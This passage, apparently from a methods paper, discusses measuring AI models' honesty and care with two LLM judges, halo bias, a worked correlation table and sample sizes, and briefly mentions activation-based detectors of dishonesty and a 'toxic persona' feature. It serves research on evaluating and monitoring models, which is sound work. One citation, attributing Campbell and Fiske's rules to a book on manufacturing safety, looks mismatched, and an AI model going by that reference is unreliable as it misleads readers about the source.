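Readings of a model's activations could in principle avoid this problem, since they don't depend only on what the model writes. One possible measure is the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. But researchers still have to decide what a feature means. If they interpret it using answers that a judge has labelled harmful, the judge's mistakes will affect the interpretation. A detector trained on the judge's labels to recognise "dishonest" activations would inherit the same mistakes.

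Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers do not yet understand models' internals well enough to use them to assess safety rigorously. For now, activations are more useful as a check on other measures than as an independent rater.

### Two propensities and two judges

Suppose researchers want to know whether honesty and care for the user vary together across models. Judges A and B each score every model on both propensities, which gives four scores per model and six correlations. Two of these compare the judges' scores on the same propensity and show how well the judges agree. The other four compare honesty with care:

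- A's honesty score with A's care score
- B's honesty score with B's care score
- A's honesty score with B's care score
- B's honesty score with A's care score

A disposition that affects both honesty and care raises all four, while halo specific to each judge raises only the first two. Every score in the following table loads .8 on the propensity it measures.

| What is really happening | Honesty and care, same judge | Honesty and care, different judges | Agreement on one propensity |
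|---|---|---|---|
| The propensities correlate .50, with no halo | .32 | .32 | .64 |
| The propensities are unrelated, and each judge has its own halo | .32 | 0 | .64 |
| The propensities correlate .25, and each judge has its own weaker halo | .32 | .16 | .64 |
| The propensities are unrelated, and the judges' halos correlate .5 | .32 | .16 | .80 |

A study with only one judge would find a correlation of .32 in every case. Adding a second judge makes it possible to tell the first three cases apart. In the third, for example, dividing the correlation across judges (.16) by the agreement between them (.64) gives the true correlation of .25.

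In the last row, the same calculation gives .16 / .80, or .20, although honesty and care are unrelated. The six correlations can't reveal the mistake, because two more accurate judges with weaker, unrelated halos could produce exactly the same numbers if the propensities really correlated .20. Applying Campbell and Fiske's rules would not reveal it either. As *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) explains, the rules require measures of one trait by two methods to correlate more highly than measures of different traits, and every row of the table meets that condition.

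Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the judges are independent. One reasonable pair would be a group of people who don't know which model they are rating and a model judge from a developer whose models are not in the study. The same judges should score every model, and they should score each propensity from different answers and in a separate call. For honesty, a simple count, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, could replace one judge, but care is harder to count.

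Researchers can also test the judges in a way that would be difficult to arrange with people. They could write equal numbers of answers that are honest and kind, honest and cold, dishonest and kind, and dishonest and cold. Honesty and care are then unrelated by design, so any correlation between A's honesty scores and B's care scores must come from bias or chance. If A rates kind answers as more honest, its honesty scores will correlate with B's care scores even if B is unbiased.

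The main study would need about 75 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .32 between different judges' scores, and about 300 to have the same chance of detecting one of .16. Contreras had 25 released models, and Hunter and colleagues had at most 89 altered versions of any one model. A study of this size would probably have to use altered versions, so its result would depend partly on how the researchers altered them.
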